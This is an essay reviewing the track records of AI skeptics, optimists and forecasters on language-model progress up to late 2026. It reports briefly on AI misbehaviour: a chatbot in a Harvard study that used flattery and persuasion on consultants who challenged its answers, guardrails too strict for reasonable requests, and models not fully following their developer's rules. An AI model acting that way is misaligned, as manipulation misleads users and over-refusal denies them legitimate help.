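A system that proves hard theorems can still fail at easy tasks. In one psychological test, people see the name of a colour printed in ink of a different colour and have to name the ink. The word is irrelevant to the task, but it slows people down. According to PsyPost, GPT-4o named the ink correctly 91% of the time on lists of five such words and 1% of the time on lists of 20. Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell to 10% on lists of 40.

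Meaning can interfere with a model's handling of grammar in the same way. *The Dog the Cat Chased Stumped the Model* (2025) compares plausible and implausible sentences with clauses nested inside one another. Someone who knows that cats chase mice can often guess who chased whom without working out the grammar, so a correct answer about a plausible sentence does not show that a model parsed it. The three models in the comparison became less accurate as the nesting deepened.

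These models date from 2025 or earlier. Results from 2026 show a similar but less severe weakness in smaller models, including the open ones that Lu and colleagues and Zhao tested. Among stronger models, GPT-5 rose from 65.6% to 88.9% with more effort, which suggests that working longer removes much of the weakness on confusing sentences. The best models of late 2026 were uneven in other ways. GPT-6.2 Astra still made many wrong guesses about specialist facts in the same month as the proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

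Because models' abilities are uneven, success on a hard task is not a good reason to trust a model with an easy one. But unevenness is weak evidence that models can't reason. Most people failed the question about the man and the deer, and nobody concludes from this that people can't reason. *LLM and Human Modes of Representation* (2026) suggests that some differences between people and models come from people's far more limited memory.

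### How defenders of the essay reply

In *Caricaturing Noam Chomsky*, Marcus defended the essay within days and complained about smug critics. One of them was Bender, who agreed with Chomsky about little except the chatbots' limits. She objected that he focused too much on grammar, which Marcus thought was true but irrelevant.

A commenter on Aaronson's blog went further in defending the essay. He argued that it was about the system's capabilities, not its output, so a correct reading of the sentence about John shows only that ChatGPT seems to have interpreted it. Aaronson replied that by this standard, the models used by millions of programmers only seem to write working code. If no output could count as evidence of understanding, the claim that language models lack it has no implications for what they will do, and neither a misread sentence nor a proved theorem can test it. The claim could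 still matter to philosophers and to people deciding how to treat such systems.

*Beyond Big Data* (Mandal and Sengupta, June 2026) defended a similar position a month after the result on Erdős's problem. It accepts that language models predict text with remarkable accuracy, but argues that biology shapes how people acquire language, and that treating a useful program as one that understands could do harm in schools.

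Another defence, made by Bowers and Mitchell, is that language models need many orders of magnitude more text than a child hears. The essay was right about this, and still is. Piantadosi (2024), in *Modern language models refute Chomsky’s approach to language*, argues that the models nevertheless undermine strong claims about innate grammar.

### The verdicts on reasoning

| Claim | Narrow reading | Broad reading |
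|---|---|---|
| Chomsky and colleagues, March 2023: such programs may well misread "John is too stubborn to talk to" | Refuted | Refuted |
| They cannot explain the rules of English syntax | Held so far | Refuted |
| They learn possible and impossible languages equally easily | Partly right | Partly right |
| They learn from far more data than a child does | Held so far | Held so far |
| They cannot say what could not be the case | Partly right | Refuted |
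| They have no true intelligence or understanding | Too vague to score | Too vague to score |
| Brooks, March 2023: "GPT-n cannot reason" | Partly right | Refuted |

The essay's easiest claim to check was that language models may well misread the sentence about John. ChatGPT interpreted the sentence correctly on the day the essay was published. The words "may well" make the claim a smaller error than a flat prediction would have been, and weaker models do misread related sentences.

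On the narrow reading, Brooks and the Chomsky group described the chatbots of 2023 fairly well. GPT-4 could follow short arguments but could not reliably complete a longer analysis. However, Brooks's *n* stood for every later version, and an OpenAI model has since settled an eighty-year-old question in mathematics, which meets any reasonable standard for reasoning.

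## Track records of skeptics, optimists and forecasters

On Christmas Day 2022, Marcus published seven predictions about GPT-4, which OpenAI released less than three months later. They test a skeptic better than most quotations do, because he made them together, in advance, about a named product. Though a skeptic, he also wrote that GPT-4 would impress everyone and "totally eclipse ChatGPT".

### Seven predictions for GPT-4

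Marcus first predicted that GPT-4 would be hard to control, "a bull in a china shop" that would make stupid errors nobody could predict in advance. It was already making such errors in public before its official release, as the model behind Microsoft's Sydney. Systems of 2026 behave much better in ordinary conversation, but they still fail at unexpected tasks. GPT-5.6 Luna, for example, failed about two-thirds of a set of everyday digital tasks.

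He also predicted unreliable reasoning about the physical, psychological and mathematical world, particularly in long and complex scenarios, and untrustworthy medical advice. Both predictions were true of GPT-4, and OpenAI forbade customers to use the model for health advice. The prediction about mathematics is now clearly wrong, since AI has settled problems that mathematicians had been unable to solve for decades. The medical prediction has also held up poorly, because the best models have since given safer advice than generalist doctors. The prediction about long scenarios has held up better, as some models still lose accuracy when a task gets longer.

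The third prediction was that fluent hallucinations would "still be common, and easily induced". Nearly one in five references GPT-4 wrote in 2023 cited a nonexistent work. In late 2026, some companies' models guess at most questions they can't answer, while other companies' models almost never do. Marcus added that GPT-4's guardrails would be too weak to stop determined users and too strict for some reasonable requests, which still fairly describes how the leading chatbots handle hostile use. He expected bad actors to replicate much of GPT-4 eventually, and anyone can now download models stronger than GPT-4.

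Next, Marcus wrote that developers would not be able to connect GPT-4's output to a database or a virtual assistant "with predictable results". In August 2024 OpenAI reported that the June 2023 version of GPT-4 had followed a complicated data format correctly in fewer than 40% of test cases, while a new version of GPT-4o did so in all of them. Part of the improvement came from ordinary code that blocks any token that would break the format, and Marcus could fairly call that combination of model and code a hybrid. By 2026 coding agents were routinely running commands and editing files, and the best models could solve most coding tasks using only a command line.

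Marcus's fifth prediction was that GPT-4 would not be artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that can take on any task a person can. Without outside help, it would not beat Cicero, Meta's program for the negotiation game *Diplomacy*, drive a car reliably, or guide a household robot as versatile as Rosie from *The Jetsons*. This was the safest prediction on the list, since few people expected GPT-4 to be able to drive. Marcus also wrote that it would remain a tool for brainstorming and first drafts, which was about right for GPT-4 but is wrong for agents that rewrite half a million lines of code.

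He expected alignment, the problem of making a system act as people want, to remain unsolved, and it has. OpenAI admitted in 2026 that its models did not fully follow the company's rules.

Marcus's last prediction was that language models would turn out to be only part of the route to AGI, and that within a decade researchers would shift from scaling them up to combining them with other techniques. The decade ends in December 2032. Marcus thinks Claude Code is already such a combination, while his critics think it is a language model with some ordinary software around it. The prediction doesn't specify how much a system must add to a language model to count as a combination.

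| Prediction, December 2022 | GPT-4 in 2023 | Systems of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Hard to control, with unpredictable stupid errors | Held so far | Partly right |
| Unreliable reasoning, unfit for medical advice | Held so far | Partly right |
| Common hallucinations, guardrails both too weak and too strict | Held so far | Partly right |
| Output too unpredictable for other programs to use | Held so far | Refuted |
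| Not AGI, a tool for brainstorming and first drafts | Held so far | Partly right |
| Alignment unsolved | Held so far | Held so far |
| Language models only part of the solution, field moves to hybrids | Not covered | Too vague to score |

Marcus got all six of his GPT-4 predictions right, which is an excellent result but less impressive than six independent successes. Most of the predictions follow from a single judgement, that GPT-4 would be better than earlier models but still unreliable. If OpenAI had made GPT-4 reliable, four or five of the predictions would have failed together. Marcus's judgement was correct, at a time when many people in the industry expected more.

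The 2026 column is a harder test than Marcus originally set, because his first six predictions were only about GPT-4. But shortly before GPT-5 appeared in 2025, he reissued the list for that model in *What to Expect When You're Expecting … GPT-5*, conceding that it would be a lot better than GPT-4. On ChatGPT's third anniversary, he reprinted the original seven predictions and concluded that almost all of the list remained true for GPT-5 and for every version of Claude, Gemini, Grok, Llama and DeepSeek. He acknowledged that the models had improved in quantity but not in kind, and repeated a line he had used about deep learning in 2012, that "a better ladder doesn't necessarily get you to the moon".

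His verdict depends on a change of wording. In 2022 he predicted that hallucinations would be "common", which is a claim about how often they occur. In 2025 he wrote that models "continue to hallucinate", which is true of any model that does it once. He was checking whether each kind of failure still occurred, but a failure can become much rarer without disappearing. Even by that test, his case on mathematics was weakening, because in July 2025 experimental models from OpenAI and Google reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for school students.

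His other self-assessments are also generous. In *Happy 1st Birthday, GPT-4*, published in March 2024, Marcus wrote that capability "might be reaching a plateau", since no rival had beaten GPT-4 decisively. OpenAI released o1, its first reasoning model, six months later. At the end of 2025, in *Six or seven predictions for AI 2026*, he counted 16 of his 17 high-confidence predictions for 2025 as correct. Some of the outcomes he listed are easy to check, such as the absence of AGI, but others are matters of opinion, such as GPT-5 having been "underwhelming". He did expect to do less well in 2026 because, he said, the field had become more realistic and open-minded.

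### The questions that stopped working

Marcus was publishing questions that language models got wrong long before ChatGPT. In January 2020 he tried to show that GPT-2 did not understand what it wrote. Given four plates with one cookie on each, it gave the total number of cookies as "24, 5 as a topping and 2 as the filling". That August, he and the computer scientist Ernest Davis tried to show the same of GPT-3. It added "You are now dead" to a prompt about a thirsty person drinking cranberry juice with a teaspoon of grape juice in it.

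In 2022 the blogger Scott Alexander tried some of these prompts on an improved GPT-3, as he reported in Astral Codex Ten's *My Bet*. It got between five and seven of the nine prompts that GPT-2 had failed, depending on how strictly he marked, and 4.5 of the six that the older GPT-3 had failed. He also tried similar prompts of his own, in case OpenAI had trained the model on the published ones. Alexander described a cycle in which a new model appears, a critic finds trivial tasks it fails, and the next model does them. He added that the critic could still be right about intelligence, because a better version of ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s, might fix every fault people had found in the original and still understand nothing.

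Davis and Marcus (2022), in *Experiments in Commonsense Reasoning in GPT-3*, replied by running their whole set again, including the prompts GPT-3 had originally got right:

| | Runs | Success | Failure | Flawed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, August 2020 | 157 | 45% | 45% | 10% |
| GPT-3, June 2022 | 80 | 50% | 40% | 10% |

A gain of five points on sets this small could easily be chance. Davis and Marcus objected that Alexander could only have found improvement, because he had retested only failures. They were right. Suppose a model answers at random and is right half the time. It fails about 50 of 100 questions, and on a second attempt it gets about 25 of those 50 right without having improved. Davis and Marcus retested earlier successes, which is the only way to find losses, and found some. In 2020 GPT-3 had correctly answered that six frogs on a log become seven when two leave and three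 join, but in 2022 it answered five.

Davis and Marcus also graded strictly. In one story the narrator has a meeting at 3:30 and a train at 4:30, and the new model wrote that the meeting ran for over an hour and the narrator just caught the train. That is an error, but a much subtler one than the death by grape juice. They noted that the bizarre answers had become rarer.

In *GPT-4 solves Gary Marcus-induced flubs* (2023), a user of the forum LessWrong reported that GPT-4 answered all 15 of the prompts in Alexander's post correctly. OpenAI had probably trained GPT-4 on web pages that discussed the prompts, and Marcus had warned against testing models on well-known examples for that reason. One commenter had rephrased a couple of the prompts and found no drop in performance. Another pointed out that those pages mostly reproduced GPT-3's wrong answers, so GPT-4 was unlikely to have learned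 the right ones from them.

None of this contradicts his Christmas predictions that GPT-4 would solve many individual items from earlier benchmarks and stumble over longer ones. He had already told Alexander that models were becoming more likely to get any given example right while the underlying problem remained (quoted in Astral Codex Ten's *Somewhat Contra Marcus On AI Scaling*). If that is his position, though, the lists were never good evidence for it, because they showed what one model could do in one year. A commenter on the LessWrong post proposed a better test, which was to build a benchmark for the supposedly hard class of problem and see whether successive models keep failing it. Another commenter defended the practice of finding new failures. Nobody has an exact definition of general intelligence, so anyone who says a model has it should expect people to keep looking for what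 is missing.

### Two machines grade 2,218 claims

Seven predictions are a small sample of Gary Marcus's writing, since he publishes several times a week. In *Analysis of Gary Marcus's AI Claims Shows He's More Right Than Wrong*, davegoldblatt (2026) used Claude and ChatGPT to extract every testable claim from Marcus's whole newsletter, 474 posts from May 2022 onwards. The two models found 2,218 claims and scored them against the evidence as of 2 March 2026.

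Claude marked each claim individually, using its own judgement. ChatGPT grouped the claims into 164 themes and compared these with documents from AI companies, as a more conservative check. The two sets of marks were then reconciled. According to the dataset's creator, the two models agreed on the clearest groups, such as claims about security flaws and predictions of a financial bubble, and disagreed on marginal cases.

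The marks vary by subject. Marcus did best when he described a specific technical fault. The models marked 57% of the 120 claims about hallucination as supported, and 41% of the 63 claims about an AI bubble as contradicted. Among his technical claims, the ones that deep learning, the training of large neural networks, was hitting a wall fared worst, and he made them more often as contrary evidence accumulated. These details come from the creator's answers in a discussion on Frontpage, a news site for programmers.

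No person checked any of the marks, as the creator said in the documentation. A commenter replied that readers were being asked to do the work the project had skipped. Another commenter opened the file of Claude's marks and found only each claim and its status, with no reasons or sources. For example, Claude had marked a claim that the names Tesla gives its driver-assistance features might cause deaths as supported. There is evidence for this claim, including accident investigations by American regulators, but the file doesn't show whether Claude relied on it. The creator agreed, and called the dataset "closer to a structured first draft than a final verdict". Marking 100 randomly chosen claims by hand would have shown how often the models were wrong, to within about ten percentage points.

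Even if every claim were graded correctly, the choice of claims would still be a problem. One reader found that the supported ones included "A cat holding a remote control shouldn't have a human hand," a remark about a faulty AI picture. Such claims raise the overall success rate but don't help readers judge whether to believe the next forecast. Each claim also counts equally, so when Marcus uses ten true observations about hallucination to support a false conclusion about the industry, he scores ten right and one wrong. The success rates for individual subjects are therefore more informative than the overall result that he is more right than wrong.

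The figure for bubble claims may also be out of date. On 5 November 2026, eight months after the cut-off, Marcus's newsletter ran the headline "The Generative AI bubble may finally have popped", and the next day's put the fall in the markets at $2.5 trillion. A prediction of a crash can look false for years before it comes true. It is no use to an investor without a date, and a fair scorer shouldn't give it full marks in 2026 if it was first made in 2023.

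### Ed Zitron and the price of certainty

Ed Zitron, who runs a public relations firm and writes the newsletter *Where's Your Ed At*, became one of the most widely quoted AI skeptics after 2023. In 2026 the programmer Dan Luu reviewed Zitron's forecasts in *Ed Zitron's AI prediction track record*. To avoid picking only the embarrassing ones, Luu asked ChatGPT for a list that favoured neither right nor wrong predictions, read the posts it linked to, and removed predictions that couldn't be checked.

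Luu concluded that Zitron had been wrong about nearly every prediction that had come due. In November 2024, for example, Zitron called Meta "kind of a dying company" and said that Google and Microsoft had turned to AI because they no longer knew how to grow. Meta's revenue rose 22% in 2025 and 30% in the first half of 2026, and Google and Microsoft grew by 15% to 23%. Zitron based the claim about Meta partly on an outside estimate of Facebook's visitors that conflicted with most other estimates and with Meta's own figures.

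His forecasts about the technology did no better. According to Hacker News commenter simianwords, he said in 2024 that he saw no signs that the transformer, the network design behind language models, could "do significantly more than it currently does". He also argued that year that hallucinations would not improve further, months before the first reasoning models arrived.

Zitron's confidence makes his record worse than a simple count of errors suggests. When Google forecast 500 million users for its Gemini chatbot by the end of 2025, he called the number "so unrealistic that someone at Google should have been fired". Gemini reached 750 million. Luu argues that someone who speaks with that much certainty should almost never be wrong, so even one such failure is serious.

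Luu doesn't count every apparent failure. A Reddit user had marked Zitron wrong for predicting that OpenAI would collapse within two years, but Zitron's original post said that it would either collapse or raise much more money, and OpenAI raised the money. Luu left this prediction out because it was almost bound to come true, and forecasters can improve their average score by making enough such predictions. Someone who is wrong about ten bold claims made with 99% confidence has an average Brier score of 0.98, on a scale where 0 is perfect and 1 is the worst possible. If the same person adds 990 near-certainties that all come true, the average falls to about 0.01, even though all ten bold claims were wrong.

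Luu's review has weaknesses too. He writes with open contempt, gives no overall success rate, relied on one AI system to find the predictions, and expects the post to contain errors. But he has applied the same scrutiny to optimists. He earlier found that well-known futurists were mostly wrong. Ray Kurzweil had claimed that 86% of his predictions of rapid progress were correct, but Luu found that 7% of the predictions behind that figure were.

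Zitron has since become harder to score. Pixel Envy's *How Accurate Have Ed Zitron's Predictions Been* notes that Luu found wrong predictions up to November 2025, and after that mostly predictions that could not be checked or were not yet due. In *AI Bubble 2027*, a Where's Your Ed At post about when the AI bubble would burst, Zitron said he was hesitant to give direct timelines. He may yet be right that some AI companies will fail, but a bankruptcy would not make the models less capable, so it would not support his forecasts about what they can do.

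### Promises with dates

Some optimists gave dates, which makes their predictions easier to score. In June 2023 Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind who was then running the chatbot company Inflection AI, wrote on Twitter that hallucinations would be "largely eliminated by 2025". That month in Delhi, Bagler asked Altman about invented recipes. Altman said OpenAI would get the problem to "a much, much better place" in a year and a half or two years, and that by then people would no longer be talking about it. O'Brien reported Altman's answer in the same article in which Bender called the problem unfixable.

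Suleyman was wrong whether "by 2025" means the start or end of that year. In late 2025, a fifth of chatbots' answers about the news still had major accuracy problems, and most models gave more wrong answers than right ones on Artificial Analysis' specialist questions. A year later, Gemini 4 Carbon gave very few wrong answers on a harder version of that test because it declined to answer when it did not know. If every company's models had done the same, Suleyman's prediction would have come true about a year late.

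Altman's two years ended in June 2025, when OpenAI's best reasoning model was o3. In August, GPT-5 made major factual errors less than a quarter as often as o3. Altman was roughly right about the improvement, which came about two months late, but wrong that people would stop discussing the problem. Axios' *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever* (May 2026) reported that connecting chatbots to documents had made them more accurate but not wholly accurate. It also described a Harvard study in which consultants challenged answers they believed were wrong, and the chatbot tried to win them over with flattery and other kinds of persuasion.

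Elon Musk guessed in April 2024 that AI would be "smarter than any one human" before 2026. His forecast came after the skeptics' claims, but it was widely reported and had a clear deadline. At the end of 2025, the best models could outdo most people on many written tests, but ChatGPT's agent could still get stuck on a drop-down menu. A system that fails at tasks any office worker can do does not meet the standard, though people could argue about what "smarter" means.

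| Speaker | Date | Promise | Due | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mustafa Suleyman | June 2023 | Hallucinations largely eliminated | 2025 | Refuted |
| Sam Altman | June 2023 | Hallucinations much reduced | December 2024 to June 2025 | Partly right |
| Sam Altman | June 2023 | People no longer discuss them | December 2024 to June 2025 | Refuted |
| Elon Musk | April 2024 | AI smarter than any one human | End of 2025 | Refuted |

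If an unqualified "will" means about 90%, Suleyman and Musk each get a Brier score of 0.81. A skeptic who said "never" about something that later happened gets 0.96. The difference is too small to matter, and both are much worse than the 0.25 that someone would get by saying 50% about everything.

These four promises are also all famous failures, and the earlier scoring rules warn against selecting examples that way. A fair list would include optimists who were right. In July 2025 Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, forecast the kind of progress AI would make in mathematics, and Marcus called the forecast "pure fantasy". By October 2026 AI had solved hundreds of open problems. *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) names Schmidt as one of the few people who predicted this progress.

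### Bets

In January 2023 Bryan Caplan, an economist at George Mason University, gave ChatGPT the midterm exam from his labour economics course and graded it a D. Caplan, who had never lost a public bet, then bet Matthew Barnett, a researcher who studies AI forecasting, that no AI would earn As on five out of six of his exams before the end of January 2029. After GPT-4 came out in March, Caplan gave it the same midterm and scored it 73 out of 100, which was an A on his scale and among the best results in the class. He wrote on his blog that enthusiasts had cried wolf about AI for decades but that GPT-4 was the wolf.

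The bet required five A's, so one A did not settle it. But the exam showed within two months that Caplan had badly misjudged how fast the answers would improve, even though he knew the subject and had written the questions himself. Few skeptics ran such a clean test or reported a result against themselves so quickly.

A bet shows only a limit on what someone believes. A person who bets even money against an event must think its chance is under 50%, but could think it is 49% or 1%. Uneven odds are more informative. At the end of 2024 Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, gave Marcus ten-to-one odds that AI would be able to do at least eight of ten difficult tasks by the end of 2027. Brundage loses money on average unless the chance of that is above 10/11, or about 91%. A year later, by Marcus's count, no system had done more than four of the tasks, and perhaps none had done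 any. The bet is still open.

In 2022, Marcus and Davis had also offered Musk a bet on whether AGI would arrive by 2029. Musk did not take it, and he lost nothing when his forecast for 2025 failed.

### Experts and superforecasters

Most people who follow AI made no public bets, but surveys and tournaments recorded what many of them expected. Kelsey Piper, a journalist who helped draft a review of this evidence, reports that the progress of language models in 2022 and 2023 surprised both machine learning researchers and superforecasters. Superforecasters are people with unusually good records in forecasting tournaments, mostly on geopolitics.

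In 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at Berkeley, ran a competition to forecast scores on MATH, a set of problems from school mathematics contests. The forecasters expected the best model to solve about 13% of the problems by June 2022, but it solved 50%.

The Forecasting Research Institute ran a larger tournament over four months of 2022, in which 80 superforecasters and 89 experts made forecasts and tried to persuade one another, according to Rose Hadshar and the institute. One question was whether an AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. The institute later reported median probabilities of 2.3% for the superforecasters and 8.6% for the AI experts. Models reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025. Despite the participants' long discussions, these forecasts have Brier scores of 0.95 and 0.84, about as bad as the 1.0 for a skeptic's "never".

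Participants in a Metaculus forecasting tournament expected too little progress on benchmarks and too much growth in computing power, research publications and, to a lesser degree, economic measures, according to a review by Open Philanthropy. *Through a Glass Darkly*, published in Asterisk in 2023, reviews a survey of 352 AI researchers from six years earlier and finds that their answers on 32 milestones looked "just right" as a whole.

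By 2025 some groups had become quite accurate. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compared survey forecasts with year-end results. The median forecast for FrontierMath, Epoch's set of extremely hard mathematics problems, was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. For OSWorld, a test of simple computer tasks, the median was 60% and the result 72.6%. The large miss was on Cybench, a test of hacking skills, where the median was about 20 points too low.

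Todd, a founder of the careers charity 80,000 Hours, made the broadest comparison, in October 2026. He scored himself along with everyone else, over about 18 months:

| Question | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Best FrontierMath score | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 | 40% by the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| Best score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a set of contest programming problems | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
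| Length of software task that AI completes 80% of the time | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI | Most forecasters: 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |
| Combined annual revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Large effects on GDP and employment | Most forecasters: not yet | Not yet |

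Todd's forecasts for the two benchmarks were higher than those of most experts and superforecasters, but still far too low. He found that superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress most, while AI experts did better. Heads of AI companies were mostly slightly too optimistic, and events they expected in six months tended to take six to 18 months. There is no particular reason to apply that ratio to Suleyman's 2023 promise, because Todd derived it from forecasts of what models would be able to do, and Suleyman's was about a fault going away. If the ratio did apply, the promise could come true as late as 2030.

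He gives two explanations for his errors. Progress had sped up in 2024, and he had set his forecasts halfway between the old pace and the new one, but the new pace continued. He had also been thinking in percentage points instead of ratios. A score that starts at 2% and doubles every six months reaches 32% in two years, while someone who expects it to gain two points every six months forecasts 10%.

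The largest error in the comparison is about mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of over 1,000 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences, the median estimate for when AI would solve a famous open problem, such as one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, was about 2054. OpenAI's models solved the Millennium problem on the equations that describe how fluids flow in September 2026, and the proof of another, the Riemann hypothesis, followed in November. Todd had put the chance of such a result by the end of 2027 at 7%.

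A median forecast of 2054 gives an event a 50% chance of happening by then, including some chance of it happening sooner, so the researchers were not necessarily 28 years wrong. If the chance is the same every year, it is about 2.3% a year, or 4.5% by the end of 2026. The researchers could fairly say that they had thought the event unlikely but possible. That defence works for one event, but it is less convincing when the forecasts for the Olympiad, FrontierMath and programming contests all missed in the same direction.

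### Reading the records side by side

Ranking these people and groups by their hits and misses would not mean much, because they answered different questions. Marcus forecast, three months ahead, which faults GPT-4 would have. The surveyed researchers were asked about an event that most of them placed decades away. It is usually easier to predict that a familiar fault will persist in the next release than to predict the date of an unprecedented achievement.

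The samples also aren't comparable. Marcus's Christmas list is complete, whereas the four promises in the table are well known largely because they failed, and Todd was writing in the weeks after unusually surprising results in AI research. Todd's questions are also related. A model that gets better at reasoning improves on mathematics, programming and long tasks, so someone who misjudged the speed of that improvement would get all three wrong. With so few independent tests, the records can't show that experts are generally better forecasters than superforecasters, or that either group is better than a company's chief executive.

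Comparisons are fairer when two people addressed the same question:

| Question | Closer | Further off |
|---|---|---|
| Would hallucinations be largely gone by the end of 2025? | Marcus | Suleyman |
| Would AI surpass any one person by the end of 2025? | Marcus | Musk |
| Would AI reach Olympiad gold by 2025? | AI experts (8.6%) | Superforecasters (2.3%) |
| Would AI soon make major advances in mathematics? | Schmidt | Marcus |

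Marcus beat the optimists on the two questions about whether a known weakness would be gone by a given date, and they beat him on the one about whether a new ability would appear. Models from the same companies were slow to lose their faults completely, but their scores on well-defined problems rose faster than nearly everyone expected. Believing Marcus about reliability and Schmidt about mathematics would have worked better than trusting either man on everything.

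## How to judge a claimed limit

The skeptics who were wrong in 2023 usually described the systems of the time correctly. ChatGPT did invent books and court cases, and it gave Brooks instructions for the wrong kind of Mac. The skeptics went wrong when they generalized from such faults to every later system.

### From a fault to a ceiling

Brooks wrote "GPT-n cannot reason" within days of GPT-4's release. His evidence was about the models of that month, but his claim covered every GPT model. A failed test shows how one system performs, so a critic who extends the result to later systems also needs a reason to think the cause of the failure will persist.

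Researchers were presenting old models' failures as limits of current ones before ChatGPT. *The Dangers of Underclaiming* (Bowman, 2021) documents this in natural language processing. In 2017, two researchers found a simple way to alter reading tests that made the best programs fail without fooling people. The best program they studied scored 39 out of 100 on one altered test, and a 2019 model scored 69. Later papers still cited the 2017 result as a fact about "current deep learning systems". Bowman also looked at ten 2021 conference papers on the weaknesses of language models. Five studied only BERT, a Google model from 2018, and none studied a model newer than the summer of 2019. On one common-sense test, BERT did slightly worse than guessing, while DeBERTa, a newer model that worked in nearly the same way, scored 96%.

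LeCun wrongly treated the method as fixed while engineers were changing it. His compounding-error argument depended on mistakes being permanent, but within 19 months OpenAI had released o1, a reasoning model that could correct itself while still writing one token at a time.

In February 2023, Smith and Funk inferred from a model's errors that it would be of little use, because they doubted that many companies would put up with wrong answers. Whether errors ruin a tool depends on how much work it takes to catch them. Suppose a job takes 60 minutes by hand, and a model's draft is good enough 70% of the time. If checking a draft takes 5 minutes and the worker redoes the bad ones by hand, the average job takes 23 minutes (5 + 0.3 × 60). If checking takes 50 minutes, the average job takes 68 minutes at the same error rate, and the worker is better off without the model.

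Chomsky and his co-authors inferred behavior from a description of training. They reasoned that a program trained on likely text could not say which things are impossible. Bowman examined a more careful argument of this type, published by Bender and Alexander Koller in 2020, that a system trained only on the form of language cannot learn meaning. Bowman accepted the proof if "meaning" is the relation between words and something outside language. But on that definition, a translation program trained only on text has not learned meaning, even if it has built a detailed internal model of the world. The proof therefore can't be used to predict how well the program translates, though other researchers cited it as if it explained poor test results.

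### Extending a falling line

In June 2023, Suleyman promised that hallucinations would be largely gone by 2025. There was a good argument for this, whether or not he relied on it. GPT-3.5 had made up 55% of its references and GPT-4 only 18%. If each new model cut the rate by the same factor, the next two would make up 6% and 2%.

But the same two figures also fit a fault rate that never falls below 10%. The part above that floor would have shrunk from 45 points to 8, and if it kept shrinking at the same pace, the next two models would have rates of about 11% and 10%. Two figures aren't enough to tell which will happen, and even a longer series may not be until the rate gets close to the floor. A forecaster has to know why the fault occurs. Models guessed partly because tests rewarded guessing, so the rate could stay high until developers changed what they rewarded, however much the models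 learned.

*Where AI Predictions Go Wrong*, a 2024 column that Portside republished from Vox, criticised both optimists and skeptics. It objected to a chart by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, that compared successive models to a preschooler and then to older pupils, and extended the line to an automated AI researcher. The columnist argued that the chart's scale of human equivalents was "completely invented", so nobody could know where on it an automated researcher belonged. The columnist had also spent six years hearing skeptics name tasks that language models would never do, and had seen models do many of them within months or years.

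### How often the impossible happens

The psychologist Philip Tetlock measured how often experts are wrong about what cannot happen. Collins explains in *Expert Political judgment* that for almost 20 years Tetlock asked experts to divide ten points among three possible outcomes of a political or economic event, according to how likely each was. According to a review of Tetlock's later book, *Superforecasting*, the study covered 284 experts and 82,361 predictions. About 15% of the events that experts gave little or no chance happened anyway, and about 27% of the events they called "sure things" did not.

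The scoring here treats "never" as a 2% chance, which is an estimate of what a speaker means. The 15% is an estimate of how often such a speaker is wrong. If 15% of a set of events happen, answering 0% to all of them gets an average Brier score of 0.15. Answering 15% to all of them gets about 0.13, which is better and requires no knowledge of the subject.

The 15% comes mostly from questions about politics and economics a few years ahead, so it is only a starting point for claims about technology. Popular accounts have also exaggerated how badly the experts did. The study found that accuracy fell as events got further away. It did not show that experts do no better than chimps throwing darts or that forecasts beyond five years are futile, as Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues point out in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*.

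Collins reports that in Tetlock's *Expert Political Judgment*, simple rules that extend the recent past beat the experts. So did people who drew on many ideas instead of one big one and were more willing to remember their mistakes. The simple rules are ambiguous when applied to AI, because "the recent past will continue" could mean that models will still be unable to do a task or that their scores will keep rising at the same rate. In 2022 and 2023, forecasters would have predicted new abilities better with the second reading.

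Tetlock later took part in forecasting tournaments run by a research agency of the US intelligence services from 2011 to 2015. *Improving the accuracy of geopolitical risk assessments* describes how his team collected more than a million forecasts on over 500 events from thousands of volunteers. The agency graded the forecasts by Brier score. In a talk published by Edge (2015), he credited the team's success to choosing good forecasters, letting them work in teams, training them, and using a formula he called the "extremizing algorithm", which moves the group's average forecast away from 50%. If several people each have a different piece of evidence and each forecasts 70%, the combined evidence justifies more than 70%.

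Training can also correct a common error about time. If an event has a chance *f* of happening each year, and the years are independent, its chance of happening at least once in *T* years is

1 − (1 − *f*)ᵀ

"Never" covers every future year, so a person who sees a 5% chance each year that engineers will remove a fault should put the chance at 40% within ten years and 72% within 25. Tetlock and colleagues give the example of a 1% yearly risk of nuclear war, which compounds to 63.4% over a century, though people who average the yearly figures answer 1% for the century.

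### The harm in saying too little

Bowman argued that underrating AI does harm. Many people thought it safer than overrating AI, since hype leads companies to use systems that aren't ready, and Bowman agreed that hype does harm too. But a company that can see its system working has little reason to believe a researcher who says the system understands nothing. It will then probably ignore the same researcher's warning that the system is biased, even if the warning is correct. Underrating AI also leaves governments and researchers less prepared for stronger systems, including dangerous ones.

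He proposed that anyone reporting a failure should state which model failed, whether it was much weaker than the best available, and whether someone had designed the test to trick it. The third point matters because a test made only of questions a model got wrong gives that model a score of zero, however good it is.

Bowman's argument is stronger against claims that models can never do something than against warnings. Even an exaggerated warning would have helped the New York lawyers whom a judge fined in 2023, because checking a citation takes little time. A claim that chatbots can never be reliable does more harm if it persuades a hospital not to test one or a government not to plan for one.

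### Limits that held

Some claims of "never" have held for generations. In 1948 the mathematician Claude Shannon proved a limit on how fast anyone can send information through a noisy channel without errors:

capacity = bandwidth × log₂(1 + signal ÷ noise)

Shannon's limit for a telephone line that carries a range of 3,000 hertz, with a signal 1,000 times as strong as the noise, is about 30,000 bits per second. Engineers have come very close to the limit, and nobody has exceeded it. Home internet connections later carried millions of bits per second over the same copper wires by using a much wider range of frequencies. A forecast that telephone wires would never carry films would have been wrong, even though Shannon's limit held.

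Shannon's result gives a number, states its conditions, and covers every possible code. He derived it mathematically rather than from a record of failed attempts. LeCun's formula gave no such number.

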